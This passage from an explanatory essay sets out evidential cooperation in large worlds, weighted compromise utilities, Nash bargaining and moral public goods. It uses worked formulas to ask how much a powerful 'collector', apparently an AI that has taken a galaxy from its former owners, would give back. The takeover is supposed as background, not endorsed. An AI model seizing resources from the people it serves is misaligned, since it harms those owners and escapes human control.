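When f is very small, this is close to 1/g. If sharing produces ten times as much value, the ratio has to be only slightly more than a tenth. The total number of agents does not appear in the formula. An agent with rare values that is correlated only with others who share them has a ratio of zero, so it has no reason to cooperate, however many agents with other values there are.

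*Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* describes the ratio as highly contested and doesn't endorse a range, though Chi personally thinks it is high enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. The ratio could be low if the things that shape an agent's values also shape how it makes decisions, but higher if following the same decision theory is enough to correlate two agents, since people with very different values can agree about decision theory. Few organisations have studied ECL, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* says ECL is not currently one of the Center's research priorities.

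The collector's ratio is the one that matters to the owners of the galaxy. If every mind that reasons like the collector also values rows of stars, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives the collector no reason to share.

### Helping agents who cannot repay

The collector's own decision is its evidence about what the others do, so it doesn't need to send a message, sign a contract or check that anyone has kept a promise. Victoria had to worry that Paul would secretly eat meat, but under ECL cheating is self-defeating, because a collector that only pretends to share has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are pretending too. Oesterheld concludes that only sincere attempts to help are worthwhile. The collector still has to judge how many agents reason as it does, and it can't check its estimate.

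ECL also differs from trade in which agents predict each other and help only if they expect help in return. In ECL, the collector needs a general idea of what its partners value, but not a detailed model of any one of them.

An agent can gain by helping another agent that cannot help it in return. Chi and Aldred describe three agents with similar ways of making decisions. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. B cannot help A, but if each agent sees the choice as one between keeping and giving, A's decision to give is evidence that C will give too, and A can expect $7 instead of $1.

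The correlations don't have to be perfect, but each agent needs enough influence over its own benefactor. A needs an influence of more than 1/7 over C, B more than 1/4 over A, and C more than 2/5 over B. If the influence is 0.3 in each case, C has no reason to give. If A can work this out, A has no reason to give either, and then neither does B, so the least willing agent can make the whole circle fail.

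Although real choices aren't labelled "cooperate" and "defect", Chi and Aldred suggest that very different agents may still face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to helping others who do ECL. But a collector arranging stars and a civilisation writing its laws might not see their choices that way, in which case the correlation between their decisions could be weak.

One of Oesterheld's examples resembles the owners' situation. A powerful civilisation meets a primitive one, and its leader's advisers recommend destroying the primitive civilisation and taking its resources. The primitive civilisation can offer nothing in return for being spared. But the leader doesn't know whether stronger civilisations exist, and sparing the primitive one would be evidence that stronger civilisations spare those weaker than themselves.

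Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely refuse to help agents who don't cooperate in this way at all, because no cooperator loses anything if others adopt the same rule. The collector could therefore ignore owners who would never have shared if they had been in its position, unless distant cooperators cared about what happened to those owners.

### When an agent already knows what the others did

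In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player in the twenty-person game is about to post a card saying that she will cooperate. The postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. She can now expect $2 if she cooperates and $7 if she defects. Her choice gives her almost no further evidence about the others, so her influence is close to zero and she has no evidential reason to cooperate.

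Good news would have the same effect. If the postal worker told her that all nineteen others would cooperate, she could expect $38 from cooperating and $43 from defecting. Such a prediction is useful to each player, but if all the players hear one and respond by defecting, each gets $5.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of information. In prisoner's dilemma experiments that Oesterheld cites, 97 per cent of participants defected when they knew that the other player had defected, 84 per cent when they knew that the other player had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they didn't know. Kindness doesn't explain this well, because kind people should be at least as willing to cooperate with a known cooperator. Evidential reasoning could explain it, but the usual explanation is that the participants were irrational, and Oesterheld himself doubts that people have strong evidential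 intuitions in everyday life.

An agent might avoid the problem by sticking to the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. Oesterheld illustrates this with a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just costs you $100. An agent that pays anyway, because it would have chosen that policy beforehand, is called updateless. Such an agent would also post the card marked "C" after hearing the postal worker's prediction.

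It is debatable whether this is rational, since the agent knowingly gives up $100 for nothing. A causal decision theorist can justify a more limited kind of commitment. If she learns today that someone will copy her tonight and she will play against the copies tomorrow, she can commit now to cooperating, and her copies will inherit the commitment. She can't do this with agents in distant galaxies, because her commitment has no effect on them.

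Knowing their position can also remove agents' reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a long line of players who can each keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. If they don't know their places in the line, each probably has someone behind them and has a reason to give if their influence over that player is more than 0.4. But if they do know, the first player can't receive anything and so keeps the $2. The second player can predict this and does the same, and so on down the line.

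A collector that discovers it is the most powerful agent around is like the first player in its dealings with weaker neighbours. If it also works out what distant agents have done, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) may no longer give it a reason to share anything. The owners would therefore do better with a collector that is updateless, or one that commits to sharing before it learns too much.

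## How much weight a cooperating holder gives to other values

If the collector accepts the argument for ECL and wants to promote distant agents' values, it still has to decide how much. It could hand over stars whenever others would gain slightly more from them than it would, or only when others would gain many times more.

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators act as if they had the same values, namely a compromise among the values of all of them. A utility function represents an agent's values by giving each outcome a number. The compromise multiplies each agent's function by a weight and adds up the results:

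λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

The case for a sum rests on the modest assumption that if every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. According to a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, only weighted sums meet this condition. The theorem doesn't settle the weights, and even allows the collector to give a weight of 1 to rows of stars and 0 to everything else.

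Oesterheld argues against favouring one's own values. For example, two agents in identical positions, whose decisions match perfectly, might each choose between keeping 10 units for their own values and producing 11 units for the other's. If both count their own values double, both keep their units and each gets 10, whereas if both count the two sets of values equally, they produce for each other and each gets 11.

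Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves more generally that cooperators who maximise different weighted sums waste some of the possible gains if value in one region adds to value in another and each agent can adjust its trade-offs smoothly. Suppose one agent could produce 1 more unit for Bob by giving up 1 unit for Alice, while a second agent could produce 2 more units for Alice by giving up 1 for Bob. If both make the change, Bob is no worse off and Alice gains a unit.

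Some values don't add up across regions, because how much an outcome in one region is worth depends on what happens in others. Someone who wants the universe to contain at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis gains nothing from a second proof, and can't tell whether someone elsewhere is already working on one. When values do add up, each cooperator can apply the compromise in its own region without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

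### Setting the weights

Giving each player's utility function equal weight can be unfair because utility functions have no natural scale. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla. We could assign 4 to each strawberry cake and 1 to each vanilla cake, or 400 and 100, and both would describe her tastes equally well. But if we add her numbers to another player's, the second version gives her a hundred times as much weight.

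One remedy is to rescale every agent's utility function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. This can make compromise a bad deal for some cooperators. A millionaire who gave a beggar's preferences equal weight would spend half her fortune on them and get little in return. Even among equally wealthy agents, if one cares mainly about an outcome that is hardly ever achievable, most decisions can change its score only slightly, so the compromise will usually favour an agent whose score is easier to change.

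Another remedy is to make the functions vary equally across the available outcomes. Oesterheld considers this promising, but Treutlein gives an example in which it fails. Player 1 can give up 1 unit to provide player 2 with 3, and player 2 can do nothing to benefit player 1. The two functions already vary equally, so under the compromise player 1 should give up the unit, even though no deal could benefit player 1.

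Oesterheld himself suggests choosing the weights so that every cooperator expects the same gain from the compromise, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes. This still requires comparing gains between agents, but a mistaken comparison would only change how they divide the gains, and each would still gain something. But suitable weights may not exist. If three players share two flavours of cake and value each flavour in proportion to how much they get, maximising a weighted sum gives all of each flavour to the player with the highest weighted value for it, so at least one player gets no cake unless there is a tie.

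The right weights may also depend on what the cooperators know when they choose them. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will share a cake machine. One values a strawberry cake at 2 units and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send itself one cake or send the other agent a cake 20 per cent larger. They don't know which flavour the machine makes. If both flavours are equally likely, their best plan is to send all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour, which gives each an expected 2.2 units, compared with 1.5 if they keep their own cakes. But if they then learn that the machine makes vanilla, the plan leaves the strawberry lover with nothing. If they had waited until then to set the weights, they could have sent each other the larger cakes, giving the strawberry lover 1.2 units and the other agent 2.4.

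Oesterheld thinks that they should commit to the original plan, and that cooperators in general should settle their weights before they learn who will benefit. He doubts that agents will learn enough about the whole universe to shift the weights much.

In practice nobody could write the compromise function down, since people can't formally describe even their own goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* treats a single compromise function as the ideal but uses rules of thumb for actual decisions. One of Oesterheld's rules is to leave a resource to holders of other prominent values if it is mildly useful to you and very valuable to them.

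### Choosing a bargain instead

Treutlein derives the weights from the outcome the cooperators would agree on if they could bargain. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Rescaling one party's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change which outcome is chosen.

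In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's values are linear. Bob's have diminishing returns, so that r units spent on them in one place are worth √(2r) to him. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. The Nash solution maximises

(Alice's utility − 10) × (Bob's utility − 3.16).

At the maximum, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. Alice gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84. Both gain because the first units Alice spends on Bob's values do far more for him than the last units he was spending on them himself.

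Alice and Bob would reach the same outcome if both maximised Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's. Yet Alice spends only 18 per cent of her resources on Bob's values, while Bob spends 63 per cent of his on hers. The weight on someone's utility can therefore be very different from the share of resources spent on their values.

The Nash solution also gives more weight to values that more agents hold. Suppose cooperation produces one extra unit, to be split between two agents who share values and a third agent with different values. The Nash solution gives two thirds of the unit to the shared values. The main alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives half to each set of values. Treutlein considers this wrong because the two agents would have received a third each if their goals had been different.

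Treutlein argues that distant cooperators still have to settle on some compromise, even though they don't bargain. He says simple principles support this one, so similar agents might settle on it independently. It was also the first such solution economists published, which he takes as weak evidence that other civilisations would find it early too. The solution depends on what each agent would do without a deal, and Treutlein regards that as an open question when there is no negotiation to break down. The result also isn't always stable, because some cooperators may do better by forming a smaller group.

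### Uncertainty about the other cooperators

The collector doesn't know who its partners are. In Treutlein's full model, each civilisation has a type, which covers its values and opportunities. Each civilisation uses its own type as evidence about the types of others.

The gains shrink quickly as other types seem less likely. One of Treutlein's examples has two types with equal resources, and each type's values rise with the square root of what a civilisation spends on them. Let q be the probability that a civilisation of either type gives to any other civilisation's being of the opposite type. Working the example through, each civilisation should spend a share

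q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

of its resources on the other type's values. When q is one half, the share is 50 per cent and both types gain 41 per cent. When q is one quarter, the share is 10 per cent and the gain is about 5 per cent. When q is one tenth, the share is just over 1 per cent and the gain is 0.6 per cent. Each type gives less and also expects to meet fewer partners who will give in return. With logarithmic values, whose returns diminish faster, the gains are larger and fall more slowly.

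Doubts about correlation have the same effect. Treutlein shows that if the collector thinks agents with other values are less likely to reason as it does, this is equivalent to believing that there are fewer of them. A q of one quarter could therefore describe a universe in which the two types are equally common but the collector expects only a third as many cooperators among the other type as among its own.

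In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own action. When distant civilisations can't affect one another, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to pursue its own values, so such a compromise would not be stable in this sense. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) to show how cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once could be rational. The players share a belief about how their actions are correlated, and each chooses the action with the highest expected value, given what that action indicates about the others' actions.

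Treutlein illustrates this with two equally likely types. A cooperative act is worth 2 to both types, and a selfish act is worth 3 to the agent's own type and nothing to the other. The example assumes that everyone's choices match. With one other player, cooperating yields 2 + 2 = 4, while selfishness yields 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, because the other player has the same type half the time. With ten others, cooperating yields 22 and selfishness 18. The value a player gets from its own act matters less as the number of players with matching choices grows.

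However, these equilibria don't determine the weights. Treutlein proves that any definite plan is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as pure selfishness would. The Nash solution qualifies, but so does a plan that gives nearly all the gains to one type. The proof also relies on a convenient belief that the others will probably go back to being selfish if one agent departs from the plan. It shows that cooperation can be consistent with evidential reasoning, but not that real agents would hold that belief.

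### A formula for the weight

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden considers a civilisation that can benefit either its own values by x units or the values of a randomly chosen civilisation by 1 unit, and asks how large x must be before it should choose its own.

Let v(i) be how much the deciding civilisation values a benefit to civilisation i's values, compared with an equal benefit to its own. Then v(i) is 1 if the two civilisations want exactly the same things, and 0 if the deciding civilisation is indifferent to what i wants. Let f be the average of v(i) over all N civilisations. Without ECL, a benefit to a random civilisation is worth f, so the deciding civilisation should put itself first only if x is greater than f.

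To add ECL, let c(i) be the probability that civilisation i makes the matching choice because its decision is tied to this one. Otherwise, its behaviour is independent. If the deciding civilisation puts itself first, each civilisation i is c(i) more likely to do the same, which is worth x × v(i) when it happens. Adding these up gives

x × Σc(i)v(i).

If it helps a random civilisation instead, each of the others is c(i) more likely to help a random civilisation too, which is worth f each time. The total is

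f × Σc(i).

Putting itself first is therefore better only if

x > f × Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i).

Finnveden then separates influence over civilisations that share the decider's values from influence over those that don't. Let a be the average of c(i) weighted by overlap, v(i), and let b be the average weighted by lack of overlap, 1 − v(i). Then Σc(i)v(i) equals Nfa, and Σc(i) equals Nfa + N(1 − f)b. Substituting these gives the threshold

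f + (1 − f)b/a.

This is the weight on a benefit to a random civilisation, where an equal benefit to the decider's own values has a weight of 1. The first term is the weight the decider would give anyway, and the second is what ECL adds. If b is zero, ECL adds nothing. If b equals a, the weight is 1, so the decider should care as much about a random civilisation's values as about its own.

The rule from the previous section's million-agent example is the same formula rearranged. If sharing produces g times as much value as keeping, sharing is worthwhile when g times the weight is more than 1.

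For f, Finnveden supposes there is a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonism, which a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would share. Otherwise his values will be complex, and he will care about benefits to such civilisations a tenth as much as benefits to his own. This gives

f = ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.1 ≈ 0.18.

He feels "pretty clueless" about b/a and sets it at one third. The weight is then 0.18 + 0.82 × ⅓, or about 0.45, which is 2.5 times what it would be without ECL.

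Finnveden calls these numbers terrible. He suspects that more thought would lead him to a multiplier of somewhere around 1.5 to 10. That range measures how much more important ECL makes it to influence how a misaligned AI treats distant civilisations, compared with work that mainly serves one's own values. It isn't a range for the weight itself, and a large multiplier can go with a modest weight:

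| Average overlap, f | b/a | Weight | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/3 | 0.34 | 34 |
| 18% | 1/10 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| 18% | 1/3 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| 18% | 1 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.3 |

An agent that starts out giving very little weight to others can have a huge multiplier. If b is no greater than a, the multiplier can't exceed 1/f, so a tenfold increase requires an average overlap, f, of 10 per cent or less.

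Finnveden's related guesses in *Implications of ECL* fit a weight of this size. He suggests that people should give the universe-wide values of humans who disagree with them at least 10 per cent as much weight as their own. He would be surprised if ECL justified giving random alien or AI values more than half as much.

The formula also assumes that other civilisations face a similar choice, with about the same x. Finnveden thinks this is a bit shaky but acceptable for a first attempt. The assumption matters because it replaces a comparison between utilities. Without ECL, the decider needs only its own view of what each benefit is worth, but ECL requires it to judge which of another civilisation's options corresponds to a "unit" of help, which again raises the problem of comparing utility scales.

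Finnveden's weight is lower than Oesterheld's ideal because Oesterheld assumes perfect correlation, which makes b equal to a. At a weight of 0.45, each cooperator still favours itself, so by Treutlein's theorem they miss some possible gains. Suppose each could give up 1 unit to produce 2 for others. All would be better off if everyone did so, but each values the 2 units at only 0.9 and refuses. Refusing is not a mistake by evidential standards, because each agent's choice is too weak as evidence of what agents with other values will do.

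### Why a weight is not a share

The collector can use the same formula with its own f, a and b. Its f measures how much it cares about what others want, whereas d measures how much the ceding party cares about what the collector does. If hardly anyone else wants anything that the collector values, its f is close to zero and its weight is roughly b/a. For comparison, though, suppose its weight is 0.45.

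If its values are linear, it gives up a unit only where others gain more than 1/0.45, or about 2.2 units. The share of the galaxy it gives away therefore depends on how often it finds such opportunities, and need not be 45 per cent.

With a weight of 0.45 on others' values, the collector could give away none of the galaxy, a tenth of it or all of it, depending on how much others would gain. Suppose the galaxy has a hundred regions that are equally good for rows of stars. If others would gain 1 unit for each unit the collector gave up, it would keep every region. If they would gain 5 units in ten of the regions, it would give away those ten. If they would gain 3 units in every region, it would give away the whole galaxy, because 3 × 0.45 is 1.35, which is more than the 1 unit it would lose.

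Hybrid goods could easily meet the threshold. The society described earlier gave up 5 per cent of one kind of value to achieve 40 per cent of another, a gain of 8 units for each unit lost. A linear holder with a weight of 0.45 would accept that exchange, but would refuse to set aside 5 per cent of the galaxy to produce only 5 per cent of what others could get from the whole galaxy.

With diminishing returns, the holder usually gives something, because the first units do the most good. If the collector's values are linear and one other set of values grows with the square root of its share, the collector should choose the share s that maximises

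(1 − s) + 0.45√s.

The best share to give the other side is about 5 per cent, which provides 22.5 per cent of the value it could get from the whole galaxy. If value grows with the square root of resources for both sides, the best share is about 17 per cent.

Even then, t may be much smaller than the total share the collector gives away. The weight of 0.45 applies to a random civilisation's values, and the former owners' values are only one possibility. If the collector gives away ten regions out of a hundred and only one serves the owners, they get a hundredth of the galaxy.

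### Values that get no weight

The strength of the collector's ECL-based reason to serve a set of values depends on how many agents hold them, how much power those agents have and how closely their decisions match its own. Values that no powerful agent holds get no weight, however much fulfilling them would matter to those who hold them. The owners have lost their own galaxy, but their values can still get weight if distant civilisations that share them control resources. If no such civilisations exist, the collector can expect nothing in return for serving those values.

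Finnveden leaves civilisations with only local values out of his estimate, since his decision probably isn't evidence about theirs. He also leaves out misaligned AIs at first. He then argues that including them would at most double the value of helping distant civilisations, because he doesn't expect them to control many more civilisations than evolved species do, and the case that their decisions correlate with his is weaker.

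Leaving these groups out affects the weight if they might receive some of the help, but not the multiplier. Suppose half the possible recipients have values that the collector doesn't share and make decisions unrelated to its own. A benefit to a random recipient then has a weight of about 0.23 instead of 0.45, and others have to gain more than 4.4 units for each unit the collector gives up.

Owners with purely local values are the hardest to help in this way, because distant agents whose values are equally local don't care how the collector treats those owners. The collector gives weight to sparing the owners' home only if some distant agents want young civilisations preserved, as in Finnveden's example of the solar-system utopia.

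## Goods that many value systems share

Parties who can't find a good hybrid may still have something that all of them value a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that even very selfish people might spend nearly everything on such goods if they paid for them together.

A consensus good is something that many otherwise different agents value at least a little. Only one agent or a few value an idiosyncratic good, such as the collector's rows of stars. Forethought uses "consensium" for whatever best satisfies the values people share, which might be civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Consensium is a moral public good because people want it to exist for moral reasons, and everyone who wants it benefits no matter who provides it.

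### A million galaxies

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with consensium. Each person's values are linear in both. They value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and they don't value simulations of other people at all.

Suppose each person values a galaxy full of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of consensium at 0.001. Acting alone, each chooses simulations and gets 1. If they all agree to produce consensium instead, they fill a million galaxies with it, and each person gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

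The agreement leaves people better off only if more than a thousand join. If five hundred joined, each would get only 0.5 and would do better with their simulations.

People who gave nothing and took no part in the agreement can also benefit. If the former owners of the collector's galaxy want consensium, a million galaxies that were worthless to them become as good as their own would have been.

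Milton Friedman described moral public goods before they had that name. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he wrote that he benefits when poverty is relieved, whoever pays for it, so people might all be willing to contribute provided everyone else did. *Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020) describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant, so giving a dollar away is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants get $1,000, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as the dollar he loses. Each noble will therefore vote for the tax, even though he wouldn't give the dollar on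 his own.

A commenter on *Moral public goods* objects that some people are more altruistic than others, so the most generous could pay for a popular cause by themselves. That does happen, but in the kingdom example, a noble would have to care about the peasants more than a hundred times as much as these nobles do before he gave a dollar alone. He would support the tax even if he cared only a little over a tenth as much as they do.

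### One ruler or ten billion people

Forethought also works through a case in which people have ordinary needs as well. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what the person spends on basics such as food, shelter and personal luxuries, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium. A dollar's worth of simulations is therefore worth as much to them as $5 billion of consensium. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and either one ruler owns all of it or ten billion people have $10,000 each.

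| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | $100 trillion less $400 | $0 |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Once a person has spent $x on basics, an extra dollar on them adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025, the same as a dollar spent on simulations, when x reaches 400. Anyone acting alone, ruler or not, therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations. If ten billion people coordinate, each dollar a person puts into consensium is matched by a dollar from each of the others, so it adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05. That is more than simulations add, and more than basics add after the first $100, so everyone spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium.

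Each person's utility only roughly doubles, from 260 to 505, because ten billion people is only twice the five billion needed to make consensium worth buying. With four billion people, a coordinated dollar would add 0.02 to each person's utility, and they would buy no consensium. Forethought thinks people might well value their idiosyncratic goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as consensus goods, and finds a ratio of a few billion somewhat plausible.

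A ceding party that wants only consensium does no better with ten billion selfish people who can't coordinate than with a selfish dictator. If those people can coordinate, the party gets 99 per cent of what it could have achieved with all the money.

### The free-rider problem

In the million-galaxy example, a person who keeps filling their own galaxy with simulations while everyone else produces consensium gets 1 + 999.999, or about 1,001, instead of 1,000. Everyone has the same incentive to let others produce the consensium, and if they all do, each gets 1.

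Governments deal with free riding by taxing people, including those who don't value what the money buys. Social pressure can also work, but Forethought expects it to weaken in communities larger than hundreds or thousands of people. Voluntary contracts would be fairer, since only people who wanted the good would pay for it. But even if nobody could break the contracts, people would still be tempted to let others sign and get the good for free.

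An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If it requires every signature, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or irrational person can stop the project. If it requires 90 per cent, people have a reason to sign only if their signature might be the one that meets the threshold.

Forethought models a contract of the second kind, in which each signatory pays $1 towards consensium. One possible result is that nobody signs. Another is an equilibrium in which each person is equally likely to sign. For 1,000 people who value consensium 1 per cent as much as simulations, that probability is about 89.5 per cent. The contract then succeeds about a third of the time, although success would give each person $9 worth of value for their dollar.

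Under the same model, the contract has about an 80 per cent chance of success among the million galaxy owners. Among 100 million people who value consensium a hundred-thousandth as much as simulations, the chance is well under 1 per cent. In both cases, a successful contract would give each person $900 worth of value for $1. The larger group does worse because any one signature is less likely to matter.

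Some contracts pay signatories a small sum if too few people sign. This does little to help, because people mainly refuse to sign in the hope that the contract will succeed without them. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to provide the matching money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that voluntary schemes of certain single-round types cannot guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid, might do better.

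People who can rewrite their own values have another way to avoid contributing. Someone who expects to receive a contract could stop caring about consensium beforehand. The designer would then leave them out, and others would provide what that person used to want. The designer could instead commit to including everyone who had ever cared about consensium, but people would then have a reason to change their values before the designer made that commitment.

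Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that democratic institutions can keep supplying public goods even after people settle large regions of space. However, they imagine a federation with layers of government, in which the layers that cover more territory demand less from their members. Paying for something that people across a million galaxies all value slightly would require a tax at one of the widest layers, which might not have the power to collect it.

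### When the other contributors are out of reach

A ruler who owns everything has nobody nearby to share the cost with. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could give the ruler partners elsewhere. If he spends a dollar on simulations of himself, he has evidence that correlated agents are spending on their own idiosyncratic goods, which are worthless to him unless those agents are his exact copies. If he spends it on consensium, he has evidence that they are all buying consensium, which he values wherever it is. His dollar therefore buys more consensium by a factor of

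(correlated agents who value the consensus good) / (correlated agents who share the idiosyncratic good),

counting each agent in proportion to how strongly its decision correlates with his. He should buy consensium if this multiplier is larger than the number of times more he values simulations.

A ruler with the utility function above needs a multiplier of more than 5 billion to choose consensium over simulations of himself. If nobody else values those simulations and he has an influence of 1 per cent over each of a trillion distant agents, his multiplier is about 10 billion. He would then spend $100 on basics and the rest of his $100 trillion on consensium. That is slightly more than the coordinated society spends on consensium, because he has only one person's basic needs to meet. Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰.

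Free-riding is self-defeating here, like any other cheating under ECL, and how widely people share power on Earth matters much less. But the ruler still has to accept evidential reasoning and care about consensium in places he can never reach.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how large the multiplier is, because they disagree about how closely an agent's idiosyncratic values are tied to the way it makes decisions. The quantities from the previous sections show how much depends on this. Suppose every agent values consensium, a fraction f of them share the ruler's idiosyncratic good, and his influence is a over those agents and b over the rest. The multiplier is then

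1 + (1 − f)b / (fa).

If one agent in a trillion shares his idiosyncratic good and b/a is 1 per cent, the multiplier is about 10 billion and he buys consensium. If b/a is 0.1 per cent, the multiplier is about 1 billion and he buys none. If b is zero, the multiplier is 1, the same as if he were alone.

Even so, producing consensium requires much less correlation than exchanging goods that only the recipient values. In such an exchange, a b/a of 1 per cent means that each unit given up has to produce about 100 units for others. Consensium meets that requirement more easily because each unit benefits everyone who values it.

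### Holders who don't respond to a lower price

The multiplier works like a discount. If ten billion people match every dollar, a dollar's worth of consensium costs each of them a hundred-millionth of a cent. But not everyone buys more of something when it gets cheaper.

Forethought points out that people today rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity when they learn that charities do more good than they thought. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed fraction for good causes. A ruler who behaves this way and spends a tenth of his wealth on consensium will do so with or without partners. The former owners still benefit from that tenth, but it belongs in d, and cooperation doesn't increase it.

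When a person's selfish and altruistic sides bargain over spending, each can end up with a fixed fraction if both have the same kind of diminishing returns. If the altruistic side's values are linear in spending and the selfish side's grow only logarithmically, the altruistic side gets a larger share as the person gets richer. How people with ordinary incomes divide their spending may therefore be a poor guide to what someone who owned galaxies would do.

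With other kinds of diminishing returns, coordination still helps, but spreading resources more widely can be harmful. Suppose each person's utility is √x + 0.1√g, where x is what they spend on themselves and g is total spending on the consensus good. A single ruler would spend about 1 per cent of all resources on the consensus good. A hundred people with equal shares, each acting alone, would together spend only about 0.01 per cent, because each has less and so gains more from extra spending on themselves. If they coordinated, they would spend half of all resources on it.

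A ruler can sometimes spend more on the consensus good than even a coordinated group would. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for themselves, values that unit much more than the consensus good, and has no selfish use for more. With 1,000 units available, a ruler keeps 1 and spends 999 on the consensus good, while a group of a hundred people keeps 100 and spends 900.

Forethought nevertheless considers linear values plausible for very rich people, because they will soon satisfy any desires that level off. People with linear values may also come to own more resources, since they are more willing to trade safe resources near Earth for larger but riskier claims far away.

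### A selfish ruler and the collector

If they acted alone, a selfish human ruler and the collector would both fill a galaxy with things that nobody else wants. But the ruler values consensium a five-billionth as much as simulations of himself, so a multiplier of 10 billion would make it twice as attractive to him as the simulations. The collector gives consensium no value, so it would remain worthless to the collector however large the multiplier was.

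The collector might still cooperate by exchanging idiosyncratic goods, as in the previous section, if distant agents arranged stars for it in return. But the collector gains nothing from an arrangement in which everyone produces consensium. It would have to give up its rows of stars to take part, and would learn only that distant agents were also making something it doesn't want.

How much a future holder cares about the consensus good on average can therefore be misleading. Suppose a holder has a 20 per cent chance of valuing the good a millionth as much as its own project, and otherwise doesn't value it at all. On average it cares only a five-millionth as much, but with linear values and a multiplier of a billion, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will spend almost everything on the consensus good. Under the same assumptions, a holder certain to value the good a trillionth as much as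 its own project would spend nothing on it.

### What the shared good is worth to others

A holder may devote a whole galaxy to a consensus good that the former owners don't want. Let v be what they think a galaxy full of it is worth, on the scale where their own best use counts as 1. If the holder moves a share s of the galaxy from its own project to the consensus good, cooperation adds

t = s(v − d).

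When v is 1, this is the earlier formula for t. When v is less than d, the owners lose.

Forethought gives two examples of agreements that could make a galaxy worth less to its former owners. People might agree to leave large regions of space as nature preserves, which would be worth nothing to someone who doesn't value wilderness for its own sake, or to punish wrongdoers excessively, which could be worse than nothing. If they would otherwise have spent the resources on themselves, and their enjoyment was worth 0.01 to the former owners, the preserves would lower the galaxy's value by 0.01, and punishments worth −0.2 would lower it by 0.21. Forethought doesn't expect such losses to outweigh the gains in general, since most people's values aren't directly opposed.

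People may also coordinate on a good that only some of them share. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values benefits to his nation a hundredth as much as simulations of himself, and consensium a ten-thousandth as much. A billion of the world's ten billion people share his nationalism. Coordinating with them would multiply his value by 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million, while coordinating with everyone on consensium would multiply it by only 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million. He therefore chooses to benefit his nation, though outsiders may value that no more than they value his simulations.

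It is hard to know what the widest coalitions would choose. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that these things are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them is weak evidence that people want the same things for their own sake. Civilisations that practise ECL might similarly all value survival, growth and knowledge, which would be worth little to owners who care only about happiness.

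A coalition of humans might fill galaxies with happy humans even if other kinds of mind could get more happiness from the same resources. ECL could add aliens and AIs with very different minds to the coalition, which makes a preference for humans less likely to win out. But a good that appeals to all the members might only roughly match what each of them wants. If the owners' values depend on getting the details right, v could be close to zero even for a good that nearly everyone in the universe likes.

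## Trade with agents known only by prediction

Acausal trade in the narrow sense requires the collector to predict a particular agent, which ECL does not. Each side predicts how the other would act, and does its part only if it expects the other to do the same. As the LessWrong entry *acausal trade* explains, the traders can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, so each has to predict the other very well. Each must also infer that a suitable partner probably exists.

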